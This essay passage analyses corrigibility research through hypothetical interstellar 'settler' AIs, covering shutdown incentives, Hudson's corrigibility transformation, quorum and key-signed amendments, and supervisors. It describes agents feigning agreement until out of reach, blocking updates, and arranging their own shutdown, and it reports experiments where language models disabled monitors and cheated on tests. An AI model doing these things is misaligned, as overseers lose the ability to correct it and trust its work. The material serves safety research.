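Corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction. As Soares and colleagues define it, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new agents.

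An agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose the makers meant to protect every mind that can suffer but wrote a ban that covers only animals. A settler whose final goal is the ban as written would judge a correction by that goal, and would conclude that protecting other minds reduces output without any benefit. It might even pretend to agree with its makers until it was out of their reach.

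Soares and colleagues doubt that penalizing deception would solve the problem, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They prefer a design in which the motive to deceive never arises.

An agent can be easier to correct if it is unsure of its goals. In a model called the off-switch game, an agent tries to serve a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are. It accepts shutdown because the person's request is evidence that shutting down is best. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result may not hold if the agent misjudges the person's rationality or values.

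Suppose a settler thinks there is a 10% chance that its new miners suffer. It believes that people at home would order it to stop in 90% of cases where such miners suffer and in 5% of cases where they don't. An order to stop then raises its estimate to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two-thirds. If the settler later decides that people at home would give that order in half of the cases where the miners don't suffer, the order raises its estimate only to about 17%. A settler that has studied minds for a thousand years might well think its makers' judgement out of date, so it could defer less to them as it learns.

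Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates other problems. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too small, the agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed. Their correction term makes shutting down and continuing to run equally attractive, but it can still lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The agent values each plan as if nobody will press the button, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. It therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it.

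*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a less demanding definition that may be easier to satisfy. The definition requires only that an agent behave properly in specified circumstances, and drops the rule that it must never cause a shutdown request. A settler about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage others to shut it down.

### Recent designs for corrigible agents

Some designs put obedience above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of useful work can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and ordinary usefulness, and weights them so that usefulness never outweighs the other four.

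In Nayebi's basic model, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A settler at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for each answer from Earth, so it would need an authority nearby.

For an agent that acts repeatedly and builds other agents, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of a safety failure. With T rounds and a discount factor of γ, the limit is

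total error × a constant × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where the constant depends on the safety margins in the weights. The theorem requires margins so large that its conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent cares very little about later rounds. The limit then grows more than ninefold with every extra round. At γ = 0.1, the last factor is already about 1.1 billion after ten rounds. The real risk could be far lower than this limit, but the theorem offers little reassurance about 2,000 handovers.

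Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running. A perfect checker could use such agents to determine whether any program ever stops, a task known as the halting problem, which is impossible to solve in general. This limit matters most when an attacker may have altered the agent. Settlers could allow only successors they know how to analyse, or check a successor's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, which Nayebi shows a program can do efficiently. However, such a check would not guarantee how the successor behaves after those steps.

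In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to block them. Hudson then replaces the agent's goal with one that gives each plan the value it would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later.

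Suppose a settler wants to build a mine. If it builds directly and refuses updates, the plan is worth 10. If it accepts updates, the plan is worth only 6, because an update might stop the work. Jamming its own receiver first would cost 1 but would prevent any update from arriving. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Plan | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Build directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
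| Build directly, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Jam the receiver, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the receiver, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The settler now builds the mine and accepts updates. Hudson proves that the change costs nothing in performance as long as no update arrives.

Hudson also tested the idea by describing the new goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases without the new goal and 1.0% with it. The new goal made the models easier to stop, but they still cheated in about nine cases out of ten.

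This design would have two weaknesses in a settler. Hudson notes that it does not discourage ways of blocking updates that take no effort or resources, and a settler could block them simply by letting its receiver decay. The settler values each plan as if it will refuse updates, so it sees no benefit in repairing the receiver. Its makers would have to include maintaining the receiver in its original goal. An extended version of the design also penalises actions that create successors without the same corrigible goal, but it assumes that the agent knows which actions those are, which is much of what a settler would have to work out.

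### Will later versions still accept correction?

A settler that wants itself and its successors to stay correctable has the same reason to pass on this wish as any other goal. A settler that obeys only under pressure may not have that reason. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if makers impose rules on a reasoning agent under threat of modification, the agent will treat the rules as external constraints rather than as its own values. If so, a settler might drop the rules once nobody could retrain it.

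*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the puzzle of why a superintelligent agent would accept constraints it could overcome. The agent might value accepting them, or its architecture might make them impossible to get around, though nobody has shown how to build such an architecture. It might also reason that accepting them preserves trust. A settler alone at its star needs the trust of few other agents, so its main reason to accept the constraints would be its own values.

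*The Veto Variable* mentions a more hopeful idea from Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state an agent returns to after small disturbances. If each handover weakens a line's willingness to accept correction by 1% and nothing repairs the loss, less than 1% of the original willingness remains after 500 handovers. But if each settler also helps its makers or neighbours remove half of the accumulated weakness, the loss never exceeds about 1%. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that AI systems will more often treat their goals as settled, which would make them resist correction, though it acknowledges that rival views have support.

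Even a willing settler might become unable to learn from a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent's changes to itself let the range of rules it can represent grow without limit, it may no longer generalise correctly from a finite set of corrections. By a standard bound in learning theory, about 1,700 examples are enough to choose among a million possible rules with 1% error and 95% confidence. If each rule can be 10,000 bits long, the number rises to about 690,000. A correction with 2,000 examples, written for the first settler, might therefore teach the wrong rule to a successor that can represent far more rules.

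*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an AI system that revises its own improvement process can also change its safeguards. If the revised process selects future successors, earlier guarantees need checking again. A line of settlers might revise that process many times, and the survey lists as an open question how such requirements persist over longer sequences of updates.

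### A fixed core with a revisable interpretation

A corrigible agent accepts amendments to its values, but somebody still has to decide who may make them. One answer is to prohibit changes to a short set of core values but leave their interpretation open. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for nationally controlled AI models, in which commitments to human rights and democratic values stay relatively fixed while the public revises the working rules over time. It warns that an overly rigid constitution eventually loses its legitimacy as society changes.

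For settlers, the core might forbid severe suffering, while each settlement decided what counts as severe and which machines have minds. Settlements would not have to wait for an answer from home. But news of a decision made 100 light-years away would take a century to arrive, so interpretations would diverge.

A mistake in the core would be permanent, and a loose interpretation could make a sound core useless. A settler could decide that suffering is severe only if it lasts for a year, and then torture a mind for eleven months. The makers could add a list of cases that every interpretation must get right, but the list cannot settle cases nobody foresaw, such as the mining controllers. *The Specification Trap* argues that a model trained on written principles learns which answers its trainers classify as compliant, not what the principles mean. When two principles conflict, training also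 determines their relative weight, which is hidden in the model's parameters.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its general-access models to have, combines fixed limits with openness to correction today. It sets a few hard constraints that Claude should never violate and leaves most other matters to judgement. According to a passage quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), clear rules are more predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation". Fortune (2026) reports that Claude's first priority under the constitution is to be broadly safe, so that people can oversee AI during the current period, and that Anthropic expects the document to change.

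The hard constraints therefore bind Claude but not the company, which can rewrite them and train a new model. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. On Earth, the company can look for mismatches and correct them with further training. A settler could have an equally good document, but its makers could not retrain it every few months.

### Amendments from home

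The makers could reserve the power to amend the ban. Each settler would carry a public key, a number that lets it check a digital signature but not forge one, and would accept an amendment only if it was signed with the matching secret key.

An amendment would take 50,000 years to reach a star 50,000 light-years away. A line with 500-year generations would make 100 handovers in that time. Settlers closer to home would already be following the new version. The amendment might also address a problem that the distant settlers had solved or had never had.

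A key is difficult to keep secret over such periods. If thieves have a 1% chance of obtaining it each century, they have a 63% chance of getting it within 10,000 years. The makers could divide the key among several holders, so that a thief would have to rob most of them. But a signature shows only who sent an amendment, and people at home may stop caring about suffering. Hudson similarly warns that a corrigible AI can be turned from broadly beneficial goals to private ones, and recommends limiting who may send updates and what those updates may change. A settler could, for example, reject even a signed amendment if it allowed the torture of humanlike minds.

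The makers would also have to decide what settlers should do if no messages came. A long silence might mean that the ban needed no changes, or that nobody was left at home to send messages.

### Amendment by a quorum

The settlements could instead vote on each amendment, which would need the support of a minimum number of them, or quorum, to pass. Suppose nine neighbouring settlements vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a sound amendment and a 10% chance of supporting a bad one.

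| Votes needed | Chance that a sound amendment passes | Chance that a bad amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 1 in a billion |

A higher quorum lowers both g and h. With a quorum of five out of nine, one in every 1,100 bad amendments will pass. That may be acceptable for a single amendment, but the risk adds up if bad ones keep being proposed. A seven-vote quorum would stop nearly all of them, and supporters of a sound amendment could propose it again if it failed.

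If the nine settlements are no more than 50 light-years apart, a proposal and the replies take at most a century. A vote across the whole galaxy could take 200,000 years, or 400 generations. Settlers would therefore probably vote in local groups, which could adopt incompatible amendments.

The figures depend on neighbours judging independently. Neighbours that share a mistaken theory of suffering may all vote for the same bad amendment. If every new settlement gets a vote, violators that build successors faster than their neighbours will eventually control the result. The makers could instead give one vote to each line that existed at launch, however many stars it holds, but a few small lines could then block a correction that most settlers need.

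### Changes only towards more protection

A design could also let settlers extend the ban but never narrow it. Any settler could then protect a new kind of mind immediately, without consulting anyone, and distance would delay only news of the change. Thieves and violators could not use an amendment to legalise torture.

But this rule lets settlers correct the original ban only if it is too narrow. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is too narrow and a 10% chance that it is too broad. A ban that was too broad would stay wrong for ever and might get worse. If each generation prohibited another 0.1% of the kinds of mind it could still create, the ban would cover about 86% of the original kinds after 2,000 generations, though each addition might have seemed a sensible precaution. Settlers that added fewer prohibitions would grow faster, so competition would favour the least cautious lines.

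It can also be unclear what counts as "more protection." An amendment requiring settlers to rescue victims in other settlements would protect more minds but might start a war. If the settlers' concepts changed, they might not be able to tell whether a new version of the ban covered more than the old one.

Temporary protections would reduce the accumulation. A settler unsure about a new machine could protect it for 1,000 years, after which the protection would lapse unless the settlers renewed it. The makers' original protections would never lapse, so settlers could undo only their own excessive caution.

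### Resets, tests and supervisors

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* relies more on returning to its original values than on amending them. When it faces a novel or especially important decision, it starts a fresh copy of an AI system with those values and gives it only the information it needs to judge the case. Systems that do everyday work try to do what this more thorough process would recommend. The institution tests them heavily on the situations they meet most often, and frequently resets those that do not need long memories.

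For tasks that do need long memories, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervisors that have less information about the task and so have had less chance to drift. These supervisors don't need to judge every action correctly as long as they can block catastrophic ones.

Under this scheme, nobody has to amend the ban, because the stored interpreter decides how it applies. A single interpreter for the whole galaxy would be far too slow, so each settlement would need its own. All the interpreters could start with identical values, but local systems would brief them and could influence their verdicts by leaving out information. The interpreters would also repeat their makers' mistakes. A mining system that was reset to its original state every month would lose any evidence that its machines were suffering, unless it passed the evidence on first.

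Adding layers of supervision helps only if the layers fail separately. If three supervisors each miss 10% of catastrophic actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss one such action in 1,000. If half of each supervisor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss about one in 20.

Experiments on current AI systems show another way several guards can be worse than one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects (a sepsis triage system and a news recommender) and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Letting agents criticise one another's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead was effective,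 as was having a coordinator publish a safety specification. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable, and one model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

A settlement could make one system responsible for the ban and give all the others the same written description of the ban. But if the others learned to leave safety to that system, they might not notice when its values drifted. The makers would have to have a separate system check it.

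Supervisors also need to understand the AI they are supervising. Finnveden and colleagues place some of their hopes in tools that can effectively read an AI's mind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains the current priorities of the Anthropic team that works on such tools. He is concerned that problems will become harder to catch by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models are doing more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These tools will probably have improved long before settlers leave, but the minds to be inspected will have become more capable too.

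### Tests that might break the ban

Some of these safeguards could cause suffering. To find out whether a successor would torture workers to raise output, settlers might put it in charge of a simulated mine whose workers appear to be in agony. The test breaks the ban if the simulation is detailed enough for the workers to suffer, but if it is too crude, the successor may realise that they can't feel anything and behave well only for the test. The successor might also suffer, especially if the settlers repeatedly restarted it in frightening situations.

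People already disagree about whether this concern applies to current systems. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. If a settler gives its test subjects a 15% chance of being able to suffer and runs a million distressing tests on copies of the same design, it is taking a 15% chance of a million victims, because either all the copies can suffer or none can. A rule that allowed each test because its subject would probably feel nothing would overlook that risk.

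Anthropic's usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since November 2026, but Goa notes that the policy exempts model testing and research. A similar exemption in a settler's ban could become a loophole, because a settler might call a mine full of suffering workers a long experiment. The makers could instead permit a distressing test only if an independent interpreter approved it in advance, expected it to prevent more suffering than it caused, and limited the number of copies. For tests, this would replace the absolute ban with a comparison of harms.

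Resetting a mind painlessly would not break a ban on suffering, but a mind that valued its memories might object. *Against Coercion* argues that people should respect the autonomy of AI systems that share such values. Settlers could avoid most of these problems by analysing a successor's code without running it. But they would then have to predict a smarter mind's behaviour from its design alone, which is where their ability to judge successors is weakest.
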